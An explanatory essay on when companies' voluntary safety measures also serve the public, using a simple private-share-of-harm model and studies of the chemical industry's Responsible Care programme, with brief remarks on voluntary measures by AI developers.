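# When do AI safety measures adopted for commercial self-interest also serve the public?

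## When do a company's interest in safety and the public's interest coincide?

Companies often take voluntary measures, which are safety steps or standards that no law requires of a company when it adopts them. For example, a chemical manufacturer may sign its trade association's safety code, and a developer of artificial intelligence (AI) may publish rules for testing its strongest models before releasing them. The definition refers to the time of adoption because legislators sometimes make a voluntary standard compulsory later.

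*Motivating Without Mandates* (Coglianese and Nash, 2016), a review of environmental programmes, distinguishes voluntary measures by who sets their terms. Governments write the terms of public programmes before inviting companies to join, companies and governments negotiate agreements together, and companies or their trade associations draw up other commitments alone. McDonald's acted alone in this sense when it replaced its Styrofoam "clamshell" boxes with paper, an example from Resources' *How Well Do Voluntary Environmental Programs Really Work*.

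Companies mostly adopt safety measures because they expect to gain from them, which is not a problem in itself. A refinery that buys better valves to protect its own equipment also protects the street outside. This protection is a positive externality, a benefit from a company's activity that falls on people outside the company and its customers. The difficulty comes from negative externalities, where those people are harmed instead. For example, a factory that pollutes a river can ruin the catch of fisheries downstream without losing any money itself. Whether self-interest protects the public depends on how much of the harm eventually falls on the company, and on whether the company responds by preventing the harm or by doing something cheaper.

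### Less harm than what?

A measure serves the public only if people suffer less harm with it than they would have without it. Nobody can observe the world without it, so evaluators need a baseline, and their conclusions depend heavily on which one they choose. Harrison, in *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs*, describes three. The easiest is a reference year, as in a claim that emissions have fallen by a third since 1995. A more demanding baseline is business as usual, meaning what the same companies would have done anyway, given market forces and other laws. The hardest is an alternative policy, typically the regulation that a government might have passed instead. Harrison complains, fairly, that critics tend to hold regulation to a standard of full compliance and economic efficiency, while supporters of a voluntary programme applaud any improvement on the present.

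Most of a program's apparent gains can disappear when they are measured against what would have happened without it instead of against a reference year. Coglianese and Nash report that most of the gains credited to the Strategic Goals Program, a voluntary US Environmental Protection Agency scheme, came before the scheme started. Often there is no figure to assess. Harrison cites a European Commission study of 137 voluntary agreements, of which 118 did not require companies to report their monitoring results and 47 did not require any monitoring.

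Comparing members with non-members does not solve the problem either, because companies choose whether to join a programme, and those that join differ from the start. The usual worry is that this self-selection makes the programme look more effective than it is, since the companies that find compliance cheapest, or already comply, are the likeliest to join. But it can also make the programme look less effective. Harrison recalls a dispute over the energy conservation schemes of the 1970s, some of which paid subsidies. A subsidy for new insulation is no use to people who have already insulated, so it attracts those who would otherwise have done less than their neighbours. Comparing the two groups then understates what the scheme achieved. A company may also join because its record is bad. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, a study of the US chemical industry's own safety programme,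 Responsible Care, King and Lenox warn that poor performers may join to hide their poor performance if the association cannot keep them out.

A company that joins a safety standard to disguise poor conduct has little reason to go beyond symbolic compliance, which means adopting the standard's outward form without changing its behaviour as the drafters intended. Substantive compliance means changing behaviour in a way that reduces the harm they had in mind. The two can look the same from outside, especially when the standard is loosely worded. One of the chemical industry's codes asked for ongoing reductions in waste and releases but named no amount, and King and Lenox point out that a company could satisfy it by phasing out a solvent or by using less paper in its offices. Even if the company phases out the solvent and its neighbours breathe cleaner air, the code isn't responsible for that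 benefit if the company was going to make the change anyway.

### What the company gets for its money

A company's motive for improving safety affects what kind of effort it makes. The most obvious motive is to avoid the cost of accidents. *The Impact of Industrial Incidents on Stock Market Volatility*, a study of chemical incidents, put the cost to publicly traded companies at $14 million for each injury and found that fatalities reduced market value by between $465 million and $720 million. Some precautions pay for themselves even without preventing an accident, as when a plant recovers valuable chemicals that it used to vent. Lyon (2003), in *'Green' Firms Bearing Gifts*, raises the more general idea that pollution may be a symptom of wasteful production.

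Fear of loss leads companies to guard against sudden events that investigators can trace, such as explosions. It does much less to prevent contamination that turns up in somebody else's well twenty years later. Companies that fear lawsuits also produce paperwork. A company that belongs to a recognised programme can tell a court that it followed accepted practice, and King and Lenox describe membership as a form of insurance against future mishaps. Membership offers this protection whether or not the company did the safety work, so long as outsiders find the work hard to inspect.

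Competing for buyers gives a company only a limited motive to protect the public, because buyers pay most readily for their own safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a case where this motive works well. Businesses that build on an AI model bear costs when the model proves unsafe, so its provider can charge them more for a safer one. Buyers will pay to prevent harm to strangers only if they care about the strangers and can check the seller's claims. The evidence that this happens is mixed. Coglianese and Nash cite research in which companies that joined voluntary programmes spent more on advertising and placed more value on customer goodwill. *Voluntary Pollution Reductions* (Innes and Sam, 2008) examined 33/50, an EPA programme that asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals. It found signs that companies wanted to deter boycotts, but none that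 they gained from "green marketing". The two findings are compatible, because a company with a famous brand has more to lose from a boycott and probably advertises more as well. Companies may therefore respond to consumers mainly because they fear losing them. That fear gives companies a reason to do enough to stay out of trouble, and how much is enough seems to depend on who is checking. *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards* (Christmann and Taylor, 2005) found that certified firms in China chose their level of compliance partly according to how closely customers monitored them and what sanctions they expected.

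Reputation is harder to analyse, because companies share it with their competitors. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), describe earlier work in which a recall by one drug company lowered the share prices of fifty rivals by 1 percent, and in which General Motors lost more from a recall at Ford or Chrysler than the recalling company did. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, the founding chairman of the US nuclear industry's safety institute said that each licensee was "a hostage of each other licensee."

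Barnett and King measured how an accident at one US chemical company affected the share prices of others over the following five days. Before the 1984 Bhopal disaster, in which an accident at a Union Carbide plant in India killed thousands of people, an average accident lowered the share prices of other companies in the same line of business by about 0.3 percent. The drop was about 1.1 percent after Bhopal and became negligible once the industry had set up its Responsible Care programme. Members of the programme benefited no more from this change than companies that had stayed out, which encourages free riding, or enjoying a shared benefit without paying for it.

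*The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* (Lenox, 2006) used ten years of chemical-industry data to test two explanations for why companies joined the industry's self-regulation programme. The evidence favoured the explanation that companies took part to sustain a generally useful institution over the explanation that they sought benefits only members could have. This makes most sense for the largest companies. King and Lenox suggest that a company the size of DuPont depends so heavily on the industry's reputation that it may gain overall from taking part, even while free riders benefit from its efforts.

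Leading companies find it harder to carry laggards if outsiders judge an industry by its worst member. *Weak Links and the Management of Reputational Interdependencies*, which draws on the European chlorine industry, argues that this is increasingly common. Further improvement by the leaders then achieves little, and it is more useful to raise the laggards' standards. According to *Banks' Reputation Commons*, bankers did something similar through inspections, penalties and the power to exclude. Another solution is a voluntary programme that works as a club, which Van 't Veld and Kotchen (2010) model in *Green Clubs*. Non-members cannot use the club's good name, so each company has its own reason to join.

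The share-price figures measure how investors reacted to accidents, not how safe companies were. Better information and a well-organised emergency response may have reassured investors, and Barnett and King offer some anecdotal support for both mechanisms. A company protecting its reputation has reason to do whatever reassures observers, which may or may not mean having fewer accidents. This motive can also weaken with success. In the model in *Corporate Reputational Dynamics, Private Regulation, and Activist Pressure*, a company whose reputation has improved may start to rely on it and do less.

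Companies also adopt voluntary measures to avoid regulation. In a European Commission survey that Harrison cites, roughly two thirds of industry respondents named the chance to avoid or postpone regulation as the most important benefit of voluntary agreements. For Harrison, the critical question is whether a company saves money by reaching the same environmental goal more cheaply, in which case everyone gains, or by getting away with a weaker goal. Companies can also earn gentler enforcement of existing laws. Coglianese and Nash note that members of the EPA's 33/50 program faced fewer inspections and enforcement actions than other companies, although the EPA had never promised them that. This motive encourages efforts that legislators and inspectors can see, and presumably only while they are watching.

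A company may also back a standard because it already meets it and its rivals do not. Such a standard need not change anything at the company itself. Finally, managers want to keep their staff and investors. Harrison lists workers, lenders and insurers beside customers among the people who press companies for environmental improvement. Employees see what goes on inside the company, so a certificate is less likely to fool them. They can also influence the company's priorities. Coglianese and Nash describe a study of Performance Track, an EPA scheme that publicly recognized environmental "leaders", in which the members stood out for their managers' support and for how far they had tied their identity to environmental excellence. Such motives may well survive when nobody outside is watching, though they are lost when the people who hold them leave.

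### The private share of harm

A small model puts a size on the gap between the company's interest and the public's. Suppose that an activity would do an expected harm H if the company made no safety effort at all, and that effort e reduces the harm to

H·exp(−k·e)

where exp is the exponential function and k measures how well effort works. Every extra unit of effort removes the same proportion of whatever harm is left, so the early precautions achieve the most. Each unit costs c. The company bears a fraction s of the harm, by whatever route the harm comes back to it: damaged equipment, court judgments, lost customers. Call s the private share of harm. People outside the company bear the rest.

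Society pays for all of the harm and all of the effort, so its total cost is H·exp(−k·e) + c·e. The company's own cost is s·H·exp(−k·e) + c·e. It adds effort until a little more would save it exactly what that effort costs. Extra effort removes harm at a rate of k times the remaining harm, and the company keeps only the fraction s of the saving, so it stops when s·k·(remaining harm) = c. That gives

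remaining harm = c/(s·k)

The socially optimal amount of remaining harm is c/k, which is c/(s·k) with s = 1. A company that bears half the harm therefore leaves twice the optimal amount, and one that bears a fifth leaves five times that amount. The formula holds as long as c/(s·k) is smaller than H. Otherwise, even the first precaution costs the company at least as much as it saves, so the company makes no effort.

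Take H = 100, k = 1 and c = 5, in millions of dollars if a unit helps.

| Private share s | Effort e | Remaining harm | Spending on safety | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (social optimum) | 3.0 | 5 | 15.0 | 20.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 10 | 11.5 | 21.5 |
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 25 | 6.9 | 31.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 50 | 3.5 | 53.5 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The optimum still leaves a harm of 5, because removing more would cost more than the damage it prevents, though the people harmed may object. Society does surprisingly well even when the company's share is moderately low. A company that pays for a fifth of the harm prevents three quarters of it, and society gets about 85 percent of the net gain that perfect incentives would have brought. If the company pays for half the harm, society gets 98 percent. Below a fifth, the incentive falls sharply, and at s = 0.05 the company does nothing.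 No company bears all the harm it might do, but that alone is no great objection to relying on self-interest. The objection is serious when the share is close to c/(k·H), the point where effort stops in this model.

The same numbers can also show free riding. Suppose an industry has twenty equal companies, and public anger after an accident makes them bear all of the harm, split evenly. If they acted together, they would choose the effort that leaves 5. Acting separately, each company bears a share of only 0.05 and makes no effort.

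Symbolic compliance can be treated as money a company spends to lower s, its share of the harm. Suppose a company with a share of 0.2 can buy a certificate that prevents no accidents but impresses courts and customers enough to halve that share. With s at 0.1, the company cuts back its real precautions, and the remaining harm rises from 25 to 50. The company would pay up to 3.5 for the certificate, half of what it had been spending on safety. Real programmes need not work like this, but the example shows how a voluntary measure could leave the public worse off than no measure at all, even if nobody lies.

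### When the harm is larger than the company

Liability law ought to push s towards one, because a company's interest and the public's coincide if the company must pay for all the harm it does. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyzed what happens when the company cannot pay. An injurer with assets of $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, since it loses everything either way. In another example, an electric utility worth $200 million runs a nuclear plant that could do $1 billion of damage. Even if the courts work perfectly, the utility would pay at most a fifth of that damage (the 0.2 row of the table).

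In Shavell's model, care costs x and lowers the probability p(x) of an accident whose size is fixed. The socially best level of care minimises x + p(x)·(loss). A risk-neutral injurer whose assets are less than the loss instead minimises x + p(x)·(assets), so s is the ratio of assets to loss. Shavell proved that injurers with very low assets take no care, and that above some threshold their care rises with their assets. The same distortion affects the decision to go ahead at all, so the utility may build a nuclear plant only because its own losses stop at $200 million.

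A company's interest and the public's differ more over precautions that limit the size of a disaster than over those that make one less likely. A company worth $1 billion gains nothing by turning a $10 billion accident into a $5 billion one, because either would bankrupt it.

All this assumes strict liability, where the company pays whenever it causes harm. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less than due care, so it can avoid all liability by taking due care. Shavell showed that injurers then start to take full care while their assets are still smaller than the harm. With the numbers in the table, this happens at a share of about 0.37, and above that a company would choose the social optimum. But a court has to know what due care is, which may be difficult when the technology is new.

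Insurance could fill the gap, but a company with few assets has little reason to buy it. If the injurer with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium would go towards losses it would never have had to pay. A government can make insurance compulsory, which works if insurers can see how careful their clients are and set premiums accordingly. If they cannot, the company may take less care than before because the insurer bears its losses. Shavell (2004), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, finds that asset requirements also have a drawback, because they can shut out small companies whose activities would have been worthwhile.

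Bankruptcy is only one reason a company may not bear the harm it causes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. Even a very rich company can bear close to none of a harm that is never traced to it.

### What the model leaves out

The biggest simplification is probably using a single share, s, for every harm. For a real company, s varies from close to one for a fire in its own control room to close to zero for a slow poisoning miles away, and self-interest leads it to put more effort into preventing harms with a high s. So a company can have an excellent safety record on everything that hurts it and a dreadful one on the rest, and an outsider can learn very little from an average of the two.

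The model also leaves out competition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a developer who delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. Those lost sales would raise c, and doubling c would double the remaining harm. But *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* finds that competition among the businesses that buy access to an AI model generally increases investment in safety.

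The model also assumes that the company knows H and k. Real managers have to guess, and a company that thinks the danger is a tenth of its true size will behave just like one that bears a tenth of the harm. Oil companies and chemical makers can correct their guesses using long accident records, which the makers of a new technology don't have.

AI developers have adopted three main kinds of voluntary measures: pledges to governments, safety frameworks, and provenance tools. A safety framework is a company's published rules for testing its strongest models and for what it will do if they prove dangerous. Provenance tools give people information about where a piece of content came from and whether AI made or changed it. Some of these tools rely on a watermark, a signal inside AI-generated content that a detector can find. Others use Content Credentials, signed records of a file's origin and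 edits that companies attach under an industry standard called C2PA. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds only limited evidence on the long-term effectiveness of leading developers' voluntary safety measures. The chemical industry has used voluntary safety measures since the 1980s, so researchers have had time to measure their effects.

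## What did the chemical industry's own safety programme achieve?

Most of that research concerns Responsible Care, a programme that began in Canada. In the early 1980s, Dow Canada measured public opinion at different distances from its plants. People within six kilometres had views about Dow itself, but those further away judged it by their opinion of the chemical industry, which had recently had several notorious accidents. *Responsible Care*, a case study of the Canadian programme (Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, 2004), reports that this finding helped persuade Dow and several other companies that they had to act together.

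The Canadian trade association had drawn up a one-page statement of good intentions in 1979. Several members balked at signing it publicly, partly because their lawyers feared that a court would judge the companies by it after an accident. In 1984, the year of the Bhopal disaster, the association made the commitment a condition of membership.

The US Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, followed in 1989. King and Lenox report that favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990, while unfavourable opinion rose from 40 to 58 percent. The association said it wanted to improve its members' environmental and safety performance and, through that, the public's view of them. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*, notes that it also hoped to avoid costly government intervention.

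### How the US programme worked

Members of the US association had to adopt ten guiding principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices. The codes covered pollution, process safety, workers' health, emergency planning, distribution, and the handling of products after sale. They required companies to carry out certain tasks and employ certain specialists, but set no emission levels. Each company chose its own targets, assessed its own progress once a year, and sent the association the result, signed by the chief executive. Members could "move at the pace that's right for them", according to an association booklet quoted by King and Lenox.

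At first, only a consultant who added up the scores knew how any one company was doing. Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice* describes how the association gradually put more pressure on its members. In 1996 it set a deadline of the end of 1999 for adopting every practice, and it began giving the names of companies that lagged behind to a committee of its board, whose members urged them to do more. In 2000 it decided to rank members from 1 to 191 on parts of their performance and circulate the list among them. It also offered reviews by teams of industry managers and selected outsiders, but these were voluntary, and about half the members had not had one by July 2000. The reviewers checked whether a company had, for example, a plan for transport accidents, but not whether the plan worked.

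The association said it had never expelled a company, and one board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". However, Nash mentions reports that some companies resigned under pressure.

Outsiders occasionally tested the programme. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaigning organisation, telephoned 192 member facilities and asked nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. Only 58 percent responded, and only 17 percent of those answered every question. When the group repeated the exercise in 1998, a quarter of the facilities were willing and able to provide the required information (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014, *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*).

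Some members still took the codes seriously. Nash describes a study in which researchers interviewed staff at 16 mid-sized companies in 1995 and sorted the companies into four groups. "Drifters" did little more than write down their existing practices, and "promoters" used the programme mainly to advertise a good environmental reputation. "Adopters" found it useful for improving their practices, and "leaders", which already thought their practices strong, put serious money and senior managers' time into going further. Although all four groups belonged to the same programme, the first two come close to symbolic compliance and the last two to substantive compliance.

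### Canada's outside checks

The Canadian association went further in checking its members. Its codes had 152 elements, which new members had three years to implement. In 1994 the association reported that companies past the three-year deadline had implemented 98 percent of them, but the figure was based on the companies' own reports. Critics, including some members of the programme's advisory panel of outside experts and campaigners, pushed for independent evaluation.

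The association responded that year with compulsory plant visits by a team of industry experts, a representative of the advisory panel and a local resident. The team interviewed managers, suppliers, customers and neighbours. The association later required a repeat visit every three years. It also asked one member to leave for not doing the public outreach the programme required.

These checks also had limits. Moffet and colleagues point out that the teams looked for a sound management system instead of measuring emissions, and that they were not licensed auditors like those who examine a company's accounts. A member could also break the law without automatically losing its certification. Tioxide received the largest penalty imposed until then under federal environmental law while it was a member.

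Members' total emissions, excluding carbon dioxide, fell by 63 percent between 1992 and 1999 even though output grew. But in the same years the government introduced compulsory emissions reporting, its own voluntary toxics programme and legal limits on some chemicals. Moffet and colleagues credit Responsible Care mainly with making sure that every member took part in the cuts. This is plausible, but unlike researchers in the United States, they did not have similar non-members to compare with the members.

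### Measuring pollution

The Toxics Release Inventory, a public database that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has kept since 1987, made the comparison possible. A US manufacturing plant with at least ten full-time employees must report its releases of each listed chemical if it makes or processes more than 25,000 pounds of that chemical in a year, or otherwise uses more than 10,000 pounds. The inventory includes both members and non-members, and its first entries predate the US programme.

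Adding up the pounds would be misleading, because the list includes both phosgene, a chemical weapon, and food colouring. King and Lenox therefore weighted each chemical by the inverse of its "reportable quantity", the size of accidental spill that a company must report to the government:

weighted emissions = sum over all chemicals of (pounds released ÷ reportable quantity)

The reportable quantity is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. A plant's relative emissions are its actual emissions minus the estimated amount that a plant of its size, in its branch of the industry, would normally emit that year. A positive number means that the plant is dirtier than its peers.

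Plants report their own figures to the inventory but not how much they produce, so researchers use the number of employees as a stand-in. Plants do report the ratio of each year's production to the previous year's, and King and Lenox used this to fill in missing years. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, doubt that the ratio means much, since a plant whose output fell by a fifth might enter it as 0.8, 8 or 80.

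### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. When the programme began, its members were dirtier than other companies in the same branches of the industry, and they also tended to work in dirtier branches. It is therefore hard to treat membership as a sign of good conduct.

King and Lenox used two kinds of model to test whether members then improved faster. The first compared members with non-members, adjusting for size, public visibility, focus on chemicals and current emissions, and found that members improved more slowly. The second, a fixed-effects model, controlled for every permanent difference between companies, including unmeasured ones, and the effect of membership was no longer statistically significant. However, a fixed-effects model can estimate the effect of membership only from companies that joined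 or left during the study, and few did. King and Lenox were sensibly more confident that membership brought no benefit than that it did harm.

King and Lenox also found that toxicity-weighted emissions across the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period. The industry improved faster after 1990 because non-members sped up, while members continued at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn outside attention to the companies that hadn't joined. If so, Responsible Care benefited the public even though a comparison of members with non-members would make it look like a failure.

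Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to deal with self-selection more directly by using instruments, which are factors that make a company more or less likely to join but do not otherwise affect pollution at the plant under study. This works because a company joins as a whole, while each plant has its own emissions. Suppose that regulators or neighbours are pressing Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Dow is then more likely to join, since it has to do some of the required work anyway, and membership automatically covers its plant in Louisiana. The pressure in New Jersey gives Dow no separate reason to cut pollution in Louisiana, so if emissions there change, the researchers can attribute the change to membership.

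For companies with several plants, they built these instruments from the circumstances of a company's other plants, such as the share of their emissions covered by strict federal technology standards. For all companies, they used membership of the trade association before Responsible Care existed, since a company that had joined for lobbying and contacts was likely to stay when the new obligations arrived. They also used the share of other plants in the same branch that belonged to the programme.

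The first method fails if a company that learns to clean up one plant can then clean up the others more cheaply. In the Dow example, this would make the programme look more effective than it was, because improvements that came from lessons in New Jersey would be attributed to membership. The second method fails if the companies that joined early differed in some lasting way that also affected later pollution. The analysis controlled for each plant's past emissions, and statistical tests did not reject the instruments, but such tests cannot prove that an instrument is valid.

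The results changed between versions of the paper. An early version covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and mostly found that membership had no effect on pollution per employee. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from a 2 percent reduction to a 12 percent increase, though a few variants of the model gave statistically significant increases of 7 to 9 percent. The final version, published in 2013, covered 3,278 plants over the same years. It found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent on average and its pollution intensity by 15.1 percent, while pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year. The 15.1 percent increase is above the top of the earlier confidence interval, so the exact size of the effect deserves little weight.

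Simple comparisons can also give a misleading picture of the early version. Between 1990 and 2000, toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee fell by 11.8 percent a year among members and 2.6 percent among non-members. But members started out dirtier and had more to cut, and their advantage disappeared when they were compared with equivalent plants. Self-selection could also bias results against members. An ordinary regression put their pollution intensity about 20 percent above that of comparable non-members, but correcting for the choice to join reduced the gap to a statistically insignificant 3 to 5 percent.

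Joining a pollution-prevention programme could raise pollution if companies that felt safer from lawsuits and protesters cut back their efforts, like the certified company in the model of the private share of harm. In line with this, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found the worst effects at plants that had been relatively clean, while some of the dirtiest members may have improved. But King and Lenox acknowledge that members may also have reported their releases more carefully than other companies. If joining made plants count their releases more thoroughly, their recorded pollution would go up even if the real amount stayed the same. The evidence that membership increased pollution is weaker than the evidence that it did not reduce pollution on average, which is fairly strong.

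### Did members have fewer accidents?

The same two economists got a very different answer for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* combined the inventory with records from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator of workplace safety. It counted accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. The data covered 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and contained 304 such accidents.

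Their instrument was the share of a company's toxic releases that consisted of "hazardous air pollutants", for which federal law required strict controls. A company with a high share had to cut these pollutants whether or not it joined the programme, so following the programme's pollution code cost it little extra. The equipment used to cut them burns or absorbs gases as they leave the plant, and does not prevent workers from falling or tanks from bursting.

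The study estimated two equations together, one for whether a company joined the programme and one for whether a plant had an accident. The table gives recorded accident rates, then the model's predicted rates for member plants, both as members and if their companies had not joined. All figures are accidents per 100 plants a year.

| Type of accident | Non-members, recorded | Members, recorded | Members, predicted with membership | Members, predicted without it | Estimated effect |
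|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.12 | 1.59 | 1.32 | 4.31 | −2.99 |
| Process-safety accidents or breaches related to the codes | 0.74 | 1.19 | 0.95 | 6.70 | −5.75 |
| Fatal | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 1.10 | −0.60 |

Members had more accidents than non-members, but the model estimates that membership prevented 69 percent of the accidents they would otherwise have had. Members were more dangerous to begin with. Their plants were larger and tended to be in dirtier branches of the industry. An accident at a plant with more people on site is presumably also more likely to put three of them in hospital. The analysis controlled for measured differences, including size, unionisation and past inspections, and found that the unmeasured factors that made a company more likely to join also made its plants more likely to have accidents.

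The size of the effect is much harder to believe than its direction. The first two estimates are significant only at the 10 percent level, a looser standard than the usual 5 percent, and the estimate for fatal accidents is not significant at all. The model's predictions are also inconsistent. It predicts that without the programme members would have had 4.31 accidents in total, but 6.70 of the kind in the second row, which are a subset of that total. Matching members with non-members that had similar recorded characteristics gave an estimated reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. That is a fall of roughly 30 percent measured against the recorded rate, which would still be worthwhile.

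### Why accidents and not pollution?

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's explanation is that accidents cost the owner money and many emissions did not. An accident destroys equipment and raises the cost of liability and insurance. Several of the chemicals in the inventory were unregulated, so a company that released less of them might save nothing. Prevention costs also differed, because closer attention from managers can prevent accidents, while cutting emissions usually means buying equipment or redesigning the process. In the terms of the earlier model, the owner bore a larger share of the harm from accidents, and precautions against them were cheaper.

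This is persuasive, but it doesn't explain why companies needed a trade association to get them to save so much money. The authors put the property damage from an accident at $26 million. Applied to 1,037 member plants, their low and high estimates of the accidents avoided give savings of about $180 million and $800 million a year, or between $170,000 and $780,000 per plant. Their explanation is that senior managers overlook things. Responsible Care required chief executives to sign safety reports and face their peers at regional meetings, and it required plants to audit themselves. These requirements directed attention to a problem that companies already had a financial reason to solve.

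If the explanation is right, the advantage of membership should fade, because non-members have the same reason to copy whatever works. It does seem to have faded. Li and colleagues applied a similar model to the years from 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction in accidents from membership. They suggest that the benefit may have been confined to early years and early joiners, or that the rest of the industry caught up. Regulation may also have narrowed the gap, since the process safety standard that OSHA introduced in 1992 to prevent chemical accidents applied to non-members as well. Another possibility is that the evidence for the original effect was always weak.

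The companies' treatment of their distributors also fits this pattern. Nash reports that all 16 companies in the interview study demanded more of their distributors than before and had set up audits of the firms that carried their chemicals. Some had stopped using distributors that fell short. The distributors' trade association then adopted a stricter code than the manufacturers', with compulsory outside audits, and expelled nine companies that refused an on-site review. Distributors stood to lose business if they failed to meet these demands. Imposing the demands cost manufacturers little, whereas cutting their own emissions was expensive.

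The result for deaths fits the private-cost explanation less well, since a fatal accident is about the most expensive kind a company can have. The estimated reduction is more than half, but with only about a hundred fatal accidents in the data, it could not be distinguished from chance. The pollution data would allow a sharper test, because some pollution cuts are profitable. In the mid-1980s, Dow reportedly earned a 150 percent return on its spending on pollution-prevention research. If private cost explains the contrast, members should have cut that sort of pollution faster than non-members did, and the rest no faster.

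OSHA's records cover accidents that hurt workers, whose injuries the company partly pays for. Preventing an explosion may also protect the neighbours, but the study did not count their injuries. The inventory comes closer to measuring harm to people outside the plant, and by that measure the programme did not help.

### What changed when outside certification became compulsory?

By 2002, according to Li and colleagues, the association recognised that US regulation had caught up with the programme's requirements. Stakeholder support had fallen, and companies had begun to differentiate themselves from the programme. That June the association approved compulsory third-party certification. Members had to start obtaining certificates in 2005, finish the first round by the end of 2007 and renew every three years. Companies outside the programme had no such obligation, so researchers could compare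 how the two groups changed after 2005.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, using instrumental variables to account for self-selection, and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) studied 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents.

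The published emissions paper no longer supports half of an earlier theory about when outside checks help. In their 2014 draft, Li and colleagues proposed that these checks help where a programme is failing, as with pollution, and add nothing where it already works, as with safety. For the first half, they cited an early version of the emissions paper, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), as evidence that members had cut pollution by more once certification began.

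The accident study could easily have missed a moderate improvement. In the draft's larger sample, member plants had about 55 accidents in sixteen years. At that rate they would have had only about twenty in the six years after 2005, and a reduction of a quarter would have been hard to distinguish from chance. The published study's 2017 supplement also weakens the case for Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's earlier result on accidents. Their instrument relied on companies with a high share of hazardous air pollutants being more likely to join. In the later data, with somewhat different controls, such companies were less likely to join. The relationship may have changed over time, but the reversal makes the instrument less convincing.

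Certification made little difference to emissions, which isn't surprising because certifiers assess a company's management practices, and a company can have an excellent system for tracking its emissions without reducing them. Compulsory certification added the inspections the programme had lacked, but the codes still set no limits on emissions.

### The industry's own account

Dow says that companies now practise Responsible Care in 53 countries, with requirements that vary by country. US members must have a certified management system. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers 2026* (2026) counts more than 2,000 third-party audits at members' facilities since 2004. It also reports that the most serious class of process safety events has fallen by 24 percent since 2017, and that the rate of recordable injuries and illnesses has fallen by 26 percent among employees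 but only 11 percent among contractors.

Most of the environmental figures in the American Chemistry Council's *Cutting Emissions and Conserving Resources* (2025) are intensities. Since 2017 members have reduced their greenhouse gas intensity by 14 percent and their sulphur oxide intensity by 39 percent. A company that cuts its greenhouse gas intensity, or emissions per unit of output, by 14 percent will still emit more in total if its output grows by more than about 16 percent.

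These numbers only compare members with their own past, so they cannot show how much the programme contributed to the fall in injuries, though there is no reason to think they are wrong. 3E, a chemical-safety information company, reports the association's claim that third-party audits are one of the tools that make Responsible Care so effective, but neither of the certification studies found a significant effect. To test such claims, researchers need to know which companies belonged and when. Li and colleagues repeatedly asked the association for past membership records, by telephone and email, and it refused.

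## Does the threat of regulation make voluntary programmes work?

The US chemical association intended Responsible Care partly to avoid costly government intervention. Economists have tried to work out how much a regulatory threat, meaning a credible prospect of stricter law if voluntary action fails, can make a company do. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modelled this as a bargain between a regulator and a polluter, with a legislature that may or may not act.

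### What a threat can buy

The regulator offers the company an agreement to cut pollution by some amount. If the company refuses, the legislature passes a law with probability p. The company therefore compares the certain cost of the agreement with the expected cost of the law. SRCC's *Voluntary Environmental Actions*, a set of college lecture notes based on Charles Kolstad's textbook, gives a simple version in which the company accepts if

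voluntary cost per tonne × voluntary cut ≤ p × legal cost per tonne × legal cut

The voluntary cost per tonne is usually lower, because the company can choose its own method.

Suppose a factory emits 100 tonnes a year. A law would make it eliminate all of them by a method that costs $100,000 a tonne, or $10 million in total, but the company could do it for $75,000 a tonne. If the chance of a law is 30 percent, its expected cost to the company is $3 million, so the company will agree to cut up to 40 tonnes voluntarily. If each tonne does $200,000 of damage, the law would bring a net benefit of $10 million, and a 30 percent chance of it is worth $3 million. A voluntary cut brings a net benefit of $125,000 a tonne, so the regulator should accept no less than 24 tonnes.

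| Chance of a law | Expected cost to the company | Least the regulator should accept (tonnes) | Most the company will offer (tonnes) | Average cut from waiting for the law (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.0m | 8 | 13 | 10 |
| 30% | $3.0m | 24 | 40 | 30 |
| 60% | $6.0m | 48 | 80 | 60 |
| 75% | $7.5m | 60 | 100 | 75 |

A company will agree to a bigger cut if the law is more likely to pass or would cost it more. If the law had a 75 percent chance of passing, the company would agree to as large a cut as the law could have required. Segerson and Miceli similarly find that a high enough probability of legislation makes the socially best cut possible but doesn't guarantee it. They also show that a single company and its regulator can always find an agreement that suits both.

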